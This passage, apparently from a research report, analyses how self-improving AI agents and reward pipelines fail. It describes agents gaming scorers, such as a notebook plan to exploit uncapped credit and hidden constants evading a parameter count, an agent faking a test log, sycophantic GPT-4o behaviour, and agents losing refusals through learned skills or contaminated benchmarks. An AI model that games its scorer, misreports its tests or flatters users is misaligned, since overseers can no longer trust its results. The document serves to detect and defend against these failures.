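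The next version of the referee limited the credit for eclipsing binaries and variable stars. A proposer wrote in its notebook that the existing list had already reached those limits and that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events" and in pairs of events. It then submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs, treating the gap between the two dips in each pair as a planet's orbital period. At one credit per single dip and three per pair, these claims could have earned up to 357 credits. Ganesan cancelled the session after that round, and later versions of the referee required at least three dips for a transit.

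Each of these fixes came after a proposer had used the fault. The logs cover 104 proposer runs, but the four incidents do not correspond to four runs. Eight apparent improvements depended at least partly on a faulty scorer. Three came from outright gaming of the score, two on the addition task and one on the quantum code. The other five were TESS runs scored by referees that Ganesan later found to be exploitable.

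### Why choosing the best score also chooses errors

In all these cases a system tries several candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. This favours good candidates, but it also favours candidates that the scorer overrates. Suppose a system tries five changes. Each has a true quality that nobody can see, and the scorer's error moves each score up or down:

| Candidate | True quality | Scorer's error | Score |
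|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | -4 | 56 |
| B | 64 | -3 | 61 |
| C | 58 | +9 | 67 |
| D | 62 | +1 | 63 |
| E | 55 | -3 | 52 |

The errors add up to zero, so the scorer is right on average. But the system keeps C, which the scorer overrates by nine points. C's true quality is six points lower than B's and slightly below the average of all five. In general, a candidate is more likely to win if the scorer overrates it, so the winning score tends to be too high, and this bias grows as the system tries more candidates.

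Repeated tests reduce errors of this kind if the errors are random, and the statistical Gödel machine described earlier sets an error budget for them. Repetition does not correct a fault in the scorer's rules. A parameter counter that leaves out constants will do so in every test, so repeating the test only makes the wrong result look more reliable.

Suppose that one candidate in 100 happens to exploit such a fault and gets a higher score than any honest candidate can reach. If a system tries n independent candidates, the chance that at least one of them exploits the fault is 1 - 0.99ⁿ:

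| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner is false |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The scorer scores 99% of candidates correctly, yet nearly two-thirds of searches with 100 candidates end with a false winner. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Infinity Machine tend to select high-scoring candidates as parents for later ones, so they are more likely to build on a result that exploited the scorer.

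All of this can happen without any intent to exploit the fault. EURISKO's search produced H59, and a program of that kind did not need to understand what credit was for. The search only has to produce such a rule once, and the score then has to reward it.

Capable agents can find a fault much faster than the table suggests. The Infinity Machine used between a handful and about fifteen proposals per problem. If one in 100 candidates would exploit a fault, fifteen independent candidates have only a 14% chance of producing a false winner. But Ganesan found that gaming usually appeared within a single iteration, which on these tasks meant two or three parallel runs. The notebook from the TESS search shows that this happened because the proposer did not have to find the fault by chance. It compared the credit available in different categories and chose those with no limit.

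### What hidden tests caught

In the TESS search, the hidden data came from later periods of observation. If a proposer claimed that a star dimmed at regular intervals, the referee could check whether it dimmed again at the predicted times. About a quarter of the easy eclipsing-binary claims failed this test. Without it, they would have counted as successes because they fitted the data the proposers could see.

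The hidden score was still far too high. When Ganesan rescored the same list of claims with the next referee, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. The new data had not helped much because the early referee gave too many points on both sets. A real eclipsing binary keeps dimming on schedule, so it passes a prediction test even if it contributes little to a search for planets.

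Hidden data would not have helped with the addition task either. The problem there was the parameter count. The model with its values written as constants could add, so it would have passed any number of hidden sums. On a task like the quantum one, the hidden score is only a second run of the same formula, so the false code would have received the same credit.

Ganesan credits the defence to the hidden data and to tests of the scorer itself, which used known planets, deliberately false claims and an independent reviewer. These four incidents provide more evidence for testing the scorer than for hiding the data. The final TESS referee is stricter, but it also rejects many real objects. It accepted none of 80 random false claims, 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one set and 30 of 49 known planets from another.

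The result on false claims is less reassuring than it looks. If a fault would let through one random false claim in 100, a test with 80 such claims would miss it 45% of the time. Random claims are also easier to reject than claims from an agent that has studied the rules. Even if no agent exploits the scorer, an operator's mistake can make it wrong from the start, and it can still pass its tests.

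### What the agents' own reports caught

In two of the four incidents, the agents had written down what they were doing. When asked about risks for a reviewer, the proposers in the addition task said that a person might see the fixed constants as hidden weights. The TESS proposer wrote its plan for extra credit in its notebook before it submitted the claims. The agents made both statements before Ganesan found the problem in the scores, so Ganesan recommends reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect gaming.

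It would have missed the other half of the incidents, where Ganesan reports no such disclosure. A proposer may also submit a glitch that it has mistaken for a transit, and then its notes will describe a discovery rather than disclose an error.

Asking an agent directly can reveal much more than waiting for it to mention a problem. In the AE Studio experiment, only 8 of the 43 agents that handed over the secret token told their users without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked, according to TechRadar. Agents disclosed 15 of the 117 script executions without prompting and admitted 109 when asked. However, the researchers knew which action to ask about, and an operator facing an unfamiliar side effect may not.

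Questioning an agent also helps little if the agent's own information is false. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent wrote a fake test log and then took it as evidence that the tests had passed. If asked whether its code had passed, it might well have repeated the error. An independent record of tool calls would show that no tests had run.

Such records help only if someone examines them. Ganesan saw no attempt by the Infinity Machine's agents to read hidden data or leave the sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically. A complete log of the addition task would have confirmed that the proposers ran the programs they said they had run and that the model added correctly. To find the problem, a reviewer had to read the code and decide that the four constants should count as parameters.

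## Mistakes in the operator's own experimental code

An AI system can follow its operator's code exactly and still behave badly because the code contains a mistake. The mistake may be in a reward, a prompt, a line of the harness or the network settings of a test environment. A search for score gaming will not find it, because the system isn't exploiting anything. Several operators have published accounts of such mistakes in enough detail to compare how long each one lasted, what exposed it and how they undid it.

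### A reversed sign in 2019

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful tone (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). People read four continuations of a passage and picked the most positive and happy one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to assign any continuation a reward r. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 to produce continuations with higher rewards.

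A high reward does not guarantee readable text. In a test with an automatic sentiment scorer and no other restraint, the model wrote gibberish such as "easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty:

```
R = r - β × log(π / ρ)
```

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a text, ρ is the probability the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A text that training has made much more likely gets a large penalty, which keeps the model's output close to ordinary language.

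While reorganising this code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write what the labellers would like least. Their instructions had told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

The bug lasted for a whole training run because the researchers were asleep and noticed it only when training had finished. The model had no users, so there was nothing to withdraw, and a corrected run could replace it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have allowed a labeller to halt the training.

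### What an optimiser pursues when a sign is wrong

Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the penalty, so the text stayed natural. This makes sense if the first flip reversed all of R, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty, leaving only r reversed.

The table uses invented numbers to show the possible combinations, with p standing for the whole penalty term. In each column, the optimiser favours the text with the highest value, shown in bold.

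| Continuation | r | p | r - p (correct) | -r - p | r + p | -r + p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and natural | 2 | 1 | **1** | -3 | 3 | -1 |
| Explicit and natural | -3 | 1 | -4 | **2** | -2 | 4 |
| Gibberish with a high reward | 4 | 10 | -6 | -14 | **14** | 6 |
| Gibberish with a low reward | -4 | 10 | -14 | -6 | 6 | **14** |

If only the reward r has the wrong sign, the optimiser favours the explicit but natural sentence, as it did in 2019. If only the penalty has the wrong sign, the optimiser favours gibberish that the reward model scores highly, because both terms reward it. If both signs are wrong, it favours gibberish that the reward model scores poorly.

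The mathematics explains why the 2019 model stayed fluent. With the correct formula, the best possible model gives each text a probability proportional to

```
ρ × e^(r/β)
```

Reversing r changes the exponent to -r/β but leaves ρ in place, so a text that the original model would almost never have written usually remains very unlikely. Reversing the penalty removes that protection. The optimiser then maximises its objective by putting all its probability on a single string, usually one that was extremely improbable under the original model.

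The second flip therefore made the result worse. Anyone can recognise gibberish at a glance, and an automatic fluency test would reject it, but the 2019 model's output would have passed that test.

### A reversed score in the Infinity Machine

An AI agent made a similar mistake in October 2026, in one of the three autonomous runs of the Infinity Machine. For this run's goal, the operator named a table of the smallest known sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. An agent called the scout had to choose an entry to improve and write the scorer for it. It chose networks for 31 inputs. The best known network of that size uses 180 comparators, and fewer is better.

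The system converts each result to a score between 0 and 1. For a task where lower values are better, the first number in the task's range scores 1 and the second scores 0. Ganesan reports that the scout wrote the range as 186 to 175, which gave 186 the top score, but intended 175 to have it.

| Comparators | Intended score | Score as installed |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
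| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

Three checks passed the task:

- **Calibration** ran the scorer on examples with known outcomes. It confirmed that valid networks got the right number of comparators and that invalid ones gained nothing. It also confirmed that the range extended past the record, which it did, in the wrong direction.
- **The adversarial audit** tried to get invalid networks accepted. The system replayed 23 such attempts and rejected them all. The auditor assumed that the range worked as intended and gave the record's score as 0.545.
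- **The blind re-check** came after the search. Another agent wrote its own program to test the best network, without seeing the scorer, so it had no way to notice a reversed score.

All three tested which networks the scorer accepted and how many comparators it counted, but not whether a better network got a higher score. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 and 0.4545 did not match but did not work out why.

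The mistake lasted for the whole run of 2 hours and 38 minutes. It did no damage because the search found no valid network with fewer than 180 comparators. If it had found one, the new record would probably have been lost. Suppose the archive had held the three networks in the table, none of them with children. Under the system's rule for choosing parents, the 179-comparator network would have had about a 7% chance of being the next parent, and the 186-comparator network a 79% chance. With the correct scores, the 179-comparator network would have had a 52% chance. The final report would also have left it out, because the report covers only the solution with the highest score.

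Ganesan had earlier made the same mistake by hand. In the chip-design task, where lower energy use is better, the first version of the scorer gave the original design a score of 1. Ganesan cancelled that launch before any agent had started work. He did not add an automatic check afterwards, but now plans to.

Agents did catch some of Ganesan's other errors. In one task, the checking program supplied to the proposers crashed because it contained unfilled placeholders. Both reported the problem and worked around it. A crash is much easier to notice than a reversed score, which is still a plausible number between 0 and 1.

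### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

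Two changes to a reward can each look harmless alone but cause a failure together. In an invented example, a user describes a rash plan. The main reward gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. A change that moves a quarter of the total weight from the main reward to user ratings leaves the candid answer ahead, 7.25 to 6. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead, 7 to 6.5.

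The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

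Scores on standard evaluations before launch were generally fine, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users for comparison. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test than to the testers, which it later called the wrong decision. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy.

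The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 that if the same people both train and evaluate a model, good results show only that the model has learned to please them.

### Old instructions in Grok

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code upstream of its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. The change brought back instructions that xAI had retired, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

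The update was live for 16 hours. xAI says it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so the bot apparently kept posting for some hours before the company disabled it that afternoon. xAI looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system to see what changed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions xAI identified. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. A bot that followed all three would likely join in the hostility on a hostile thread. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

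The code change may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 12 July Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because too much "garbage" came from the underlying model (post reproduced in Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, 2025). If Musk was right, removing the old instructions eliminated a trigger, but part of the cause remained in the weights.

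### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness:

| Change | Live | Effect | How Anthropic undid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less capable answers | Restored a higher default |
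| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition | Fixed the bug |
| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation | Removed the instruction |

The first was a deliberate trade of quality for speed, which Anthropic reversed after users objected. The second was a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning, which it normally keeps in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The code instead cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

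Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed this bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, one of which hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause after users reported the symptoms. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

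Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the related code repositories for context, and Opus 4.6 did not.

### Checking the order of scores

A ranking check would have caught both reversed signs. The operator runs the scorer on a few examples whose correct order they already know and confirms that better examples get higher scores. A reversed scorer fails on the first pair. A scorer that outputs random numbers would put four examples in the right order only one time in 24.

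The sorting-network check needed only two valid networks, one with 186 comparators and one with 180. The calibration step already used examples with known values, so comparing their scores would have taken almost no extra work.

The 2019 error shows that the choice of pairs matters. In the table of signs, comparing the cheerful sentence with the explicit one exposes a reversed r but misses a case where only the penalty is reversed. Comparing the cheerful sentence with the high-reward gibberish exposes a reversed penalty but misses a case where only r is reversed. An operator therefore needs a pair for each term in the formula. The check also has to use the final number that the optimiser receives, because the reward model may be correct while later code reverses its output. It can't test the penalty at the start of training, when the two models are identical and the penalty is zero for every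 text.

If the check requires strictly higher scores for better examples, it can also find a scorer that stops rewarding improvement past some point. In Ganesan's chip task, the score reached its maximum at half the original energy use. Both proposers passed that point in their first run, so later proposers could not raise the score, and one returned its starting design unchanged. Testing the scorer beforehand on an invented result better than anyone expected would have revealed the limit.

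Human scorers need the same check. The 2019 project also trained GPT-2 to summarise texts, and its labellers preferred a copy of the first three sentences to a summary written by a person for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The researchers disagreed with these choices, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that the labellers worked fast by checking whether a summary copied the text. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences, 98% of the time on news. The team could have discovered the problem before training, because comparing these two kinds of summary didn't require a trained model.

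The equivalent check for GPT-4o would have been to score pairs of candid and flattering answers with the combined reward. This would probably have shown the shift, but only if someone had decided to test for flattery. A ranking check takes little work once the operator knows which quality to rank, and in this case the best clue was the testers' unease.

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. Investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward should have scored both versions equally, but in 76.2% of the datasets it scored the answers with the creature words higher. This was in effect a ranking check,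 run only after the habit had appeared in the models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the discovery, so its coding product needed an added instruction to suppress the habit.

### Mistakes that need a different check

Ranking examples would not have helped directly with the Grok and Claude Code errors, because neither was in a scorer. For Grok, xAI could have used ordinary software before release to compare the complete instructions reaching the model with the approved text, without judging any of the bot's replies. Reviewing only the approved prompt would have missed the problem, because other code added the old lines.

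Catching the Claude Code bug required a test that simulated an idle hour and then sent at least two messages. The faulty code behaved correctly after the first message, because it was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. The fault appeared only at the second message, when the record of reasoning should have started to grow again. This test is easy to run but hard to think of before users report the symptom.

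Some mistakes may produce no symptom that users would report. During the training of some recent OpenAI models, the models that graded answers could by mistake also read the private reasoning behind them. Anthropic has made a similar error, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A model could learn to write reasoning that earns higher grades, which would make its reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Better answers would not reveal the mistake, but an operator could check for it by putting a unique marker in the reasoning and searching for that marker in the text the grader receives.

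## Harm that appears after a change has been kept

A change can pass a fair trial with a correct scorer and still do harm weeks later, because the agent may use it for tasks, users or permissions that the trial didn't cover. Chen and colleagues explain that harmless stored information can become unsafe when it stays in use for longer, applies more widely or gains more authority over what the agent does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, adds that such systems rarely re-examine where a record came from or what it was meant to cover. An agent may follow a months-old summary instead of fresh evidence simply because its search ranks the summary higher.

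Suppose morning-catchup archives any message that has gone a week without a reply. This works well in the user's own inbox, which is mostly newsletters. In a team's shared mailbox, the same rule hides unanswered complaints. If someone then schedules the skill to run every night, without changing its text, nobody sees the list before the messages disappear.

### One skill from writing to harm

Mao and colleagues call this kind of failure "skill misevolution" when the saved procedure was unsafe from the start. They divide it into three steps, which the Git hook described earlier illustrates:

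1. **Writing.** The agent's learning method turns the record of the first task into a skill. Most of the skill is useful advice on setting up hooks, and one step sends local configuration files to an outside address.

2. **Retrieval.** In a later session, a request for the standard hooks matches the skill's description, so the agent loads it.

3. **Execution.** The agent follows the skill, including the step that sends the files away. Such files often contain passwords and access keys.

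The chain can break at any step. The learning method may leave out the transfer, the search may not find the skill, or the agent may read the skill and decline to follow it. Measuring only the harm at the end would not show which step failed.

### 525 tasks and 21 combinations

Mao and colleagues built a benchmark of 525 tasks in 25 episodes to measure the steps separately. Each episode has seven blocks of three tasks. The first six blocks alternate between malicious tasks and related harmless ones, starting with malicious ones, and the agent's learning method updates the skill library after each block. The seventh block is a new session of harmless tasks, in which the agent has only the final library from the episode. In total, there are 225 malicious tasks, 225 related harmless ones and 75 in new sessions.

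The researchers paired each of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five published methods for learning skills. They also tested Hermes with its built-in method, making 21 combinations.

| What happened | Combinations (of 21) |
|---|---|
| The agent saved at least one unsafe skill | 21 |
| It retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 |
| It caused harm in the new session | 15 |

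A second, independent judge model put the last figure at 14. Some of these cases are weak. On OpenClaw, the method SkillsVote led to harm in two of the 75 new-session tasks, compared with one for the same agent without learned skills. Other cases are much stronger. With the method EvoSkill, each of the four agents caused harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks. With SkillOpt, no agent caused harm in these tasks, although on OpenClaw it wrote very general unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved.

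An operator who looked only at usefulness would have missed the increase in harm. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. In 12 of the 15 combinations where harm persisted into the new session, the agent also completed more legitimate work in that session than it did without learned skills.

These figures don't measure how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Half of the 450 learning tasks were malicious, and all four agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers also built the tasks around three patterns that an automated search had already found to produce the failure. EvoSkill learns from failures, and the experiment counted a malicious task as a failure if the agent did not complete the harmful goal. Some of EvoSkill's skills may therefore have been attempts to correct a refusal. A malicious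 user might give the same feedback, but most users would not.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, and average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, or from about 206 to 23 of the 1,575 tasks. The agents completed about half of the legitimate work in both conditions.

A few malicious tasks were enough to create the problem. In two of the combinations, the researchers varied how many malicious tasks came before the new session. Average harm was 16.0% with none, 35.3% after the first three and 41.3% after all nine. The rise is more informative than the absolute levels, because the same two combinations averaged only 4% in the control experiment.

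The agents caused harm in 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks when the malicious tasks came first, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came last, because more work followed the unsafe update. Mixing harmless and malicious examples in the same update made little difference. The unsafe step usually stayed in the skill while the method improved the text around it. Mao and colleagues propose a remedy, SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them.

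### Misevolution during ordinary work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-modification that drifts in a harmful direction, even with no attacker. They studied four pathways, through changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

The clearest result on memory concerns a coding agent that spent three rounds fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified and saved the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded. The agent's weights had not changed, and its saved strategies came from ordinary bug reports.

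An agent can also learn a shortcut from its memory. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent answered ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed, so a trial that ended at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Ten queries are a coarse measure, but the logged events account for the change well.

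In another experiment, the researchers wrote the agents' memories themselves and included past successes that favoured a shortcut. Leading models followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. One medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to stay calm and breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, so the result shows how strongly past success can influence an agent but not how often such histories arise.

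The tests of tools used 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive file, and then received a similar job in which the input might be hostile. Across eight models, the second job ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with a range from 56% to 76%. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a check that the new setting required. An agent writing fresh code for the second job might have made some of the same mistakes, so reuse may not have caused all of these failures.

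In one of the researchers' hand-made examples, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records. It still worked as intended, but it left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone.

The workflow experiment started with an agent that answered coding questions in a single step. An automatic search then optimised its workflow for 20 rounds, using only its score on ordinary programming tasks. The winning workflow generated three answers and chose the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step tended to pick more detailed answers, which may also be more dangerous when the request is harmful.

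A rough calculation shows how such an innocent step could have this effect. Suppose each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the choosing step picks a refusal only if it has no alternative. The agent then refuses only when all three answers are refusals:

```
0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 = 0.048
```

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% in the experiment.

Changes to weights caused harm more gradually. Every model that trained on tasks it had generated became less safe, and in the runs that researchers tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined little by little. One computer-use agent stopped avoiding phishing sites, which it had done reliably before training.

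Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, likewise found that fixed instructions were not enough to protect agents whose memories contained misleading entries. Supervision during learning may work better. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that feedback from an outside language model reduced the decline in safety, and that occasional feedback gave most of the benefit.

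### Why harmless experience can weaken refusals

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested how harmless experience affects seven models. Each agent stored lessons from harmless tasks only, then received harmful requests with relevant lessons added to its prompt. On all three benchmarks, every model carried out more harmful requests than before. On one benchmark of web tasks, the increases ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%, and GPT-4o from 37% to 50%. On another benchmark, the increases ranged from 1.8 to 6.7 points.

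A longer prompt can make a model less reliable whatever it contains. To test whether length explained the increase in harmful behavior, the researchers replaced the stored lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, compared with 51% when it gathered and used lessons continuously. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17% and 22%. The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the increase.

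This is probably because a successful agent's memory consists almost entirely of examples of completed tasks. Each example is harmless on its own, but together they make the agent more inclined to act. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe, and safety did not recover in longer runs of more than 800 steps.

Some of the decline in safety occurs because agents become more capable, rather than less cautious. In a minority of the inspected cases where a lesson turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the agent had previously failed only because its output was in the wrong format. The lesson fixed the format, so the agent could finish a task it should have refused. On a benchmark of household tasks, this explained 38.9% of the safe-to-unsafe changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

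Storing examples of refusals in the agent's memory reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. So an operator can't fix the problem just by adding more refusals.

These findings are compatible with the control experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which harmless learning led to harm in only 1.5% of new-session tasks, because the two studies ended with different tests. The new session in the skill benchmark contained only harmless requests, while Zhao and colleagues made harmful ones. Together, the results suggest that harmless experience makes an agent more likely to comply with a harmful request, but seldom makes it do harm when the request is harmless. The refund and medical-record examples are exceptions, and in both the agent misapplied something it had learned.

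### Lessons that reach too far

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem directly by having an agent write itself a lesson after each task. They compared its scores with and without the lesson on four groups of tasks: repeats of the original, new tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that looked similar but needed different behaviour, and tasks it had already solved.

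Many lessons raised scores on the tasks where they should help but lowered them on similar-looking tasks where they didn't apply. Broad lessons with few stated conditions did the most harm. Errors accumulated as the agent saved more lessons, especially if it kept every lesson that improved the task it came from, because testing a lesson only on that task cannot show where the lesson stops being true.

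Tang and colleagues could repair many of the harmful lessons by narrowing when they applied, so the advice itself was often sound. In the morning-catchup example, the repair would be to archive only newsletters in the user's own mailbox. An operator can look for such limits with tests designed to make a lesson fail (see the section on tests before acceptance).

A lesson can also be correct everywhere at first and become too broad when the rules change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models optimise small programs that check a user's permission before acting. One shortcut was to store the result of a check and repeat it only when the version number of the user's access token changed. This required fewer checks and passed every test. After four generations, the researchers introduced a new kind of permission that someone else could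 withdraw without changing that number. A program with the shortcut would then keep acting on permission that had been withdrawn.

After the rules changed, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe. Those optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often blocked actions that were still allowed. Those optimised by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did the original program, which checked permission every time. Trials under the old rules could not have caught these failures directly, because the optimised programs were safe under those rules.

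Old scores then kept some of the unsafe programs in use. In a further experiment, the researchers ran 48 searches with archives. They built the search system from OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive. When the system chose programs by their recorded scores, 22 searches still selected an unsafe program after 100 edits, although each of their archives contained a correct one. Rescoring the stored programs under the new rules removed all the failures on the standard tests, but a separate set of tests found a few that the standard tests had missed.

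### Contaminated tests

The tests in the cases so far were limited, but nobody had tampered with them. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) examines what happens when someone has tampered with the benchmark that a self-modifying agent learns from. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler that secretly puts a flaw into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself.

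The researchers wrote benchmarks whose tasks rewarded an insecure coding habit. They then let the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, all described earlier, evolve on these benchmarks. They tested whether the evolved agents would repeat the habit in ordinary tasks that did not call for it.

All three could be contaminated, but only under some conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine was not contaminated until the researchers changed its diagnosis prompt, which an outside attacker could not have done. The original prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Its designers wanted to keep the agent from overfitting to a benchmark, and the prompt apparently protected it against contamination too.

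Even with the altered prompt, the outcome depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-397B, the agent wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts at ordinary tasks, in both runs. With gpt-oss-120b, it created an insecure tool in one of two runs but never used it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its tools remained secure by default. The other two agents, whose prompts needed no changes, did adopt the insecure habit with the same Claude model. Several other insecure habits the researchers tried did not spread reliably. Agents that evolved on clean versions of the main benchmark wrote no insecure code on the ordinary tasks.

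The Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee of three AI reviewers approved the contaminated changes. In one run, the model proposing changes had described the habit as a security problem and suggested limiting it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction remained. When the researchers added a reviewer that could object on security grounds, it approved the first change, reasoning that the benchmark required it. It objected to the next one, and the resulting agent wrote only safe code.

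The researchers then let one contaminated version of each agent evolve further on different tests. The table gives the number of insecure solutions in 30 attempts at ordinary tasks afterwards.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered prompt) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contaminated tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tests of the same kind | 28 | 30 | 30 |
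| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests designed against this contamination | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tests failed to remove the habit because insecure code can still work, so the agents had no reason to stop writing it. The general security benchmark included a task about the relevant flaw, but that task often did not trigger the habit. Only tests written with knowledge of the contamination made a large difference, and a defender would not normally have that knowledge.

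Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a conditional version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained a safe tool but kept the unsafe one. These results come from single continuations, so the exact numbers could vary. But in all three designs, a clean score after further learning was poor evidence that the contamination was gone. Removing a bad instruction may also leave content derived from it elsewhere in an agent, and Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing this.

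### What an operator can see at the time of the trial

Unsafe examples, overgeneralised lessons and contaminated tests can all produce a change that scores well, but they leave different evidence.

| Cause | What the trial shows | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples | The agent completes the task it was given | Reading the saved procedure and the request behind it |
| Overgeneralised lessons | A real improvement on the original task | Trying tasks that look similar but need different behaviour |
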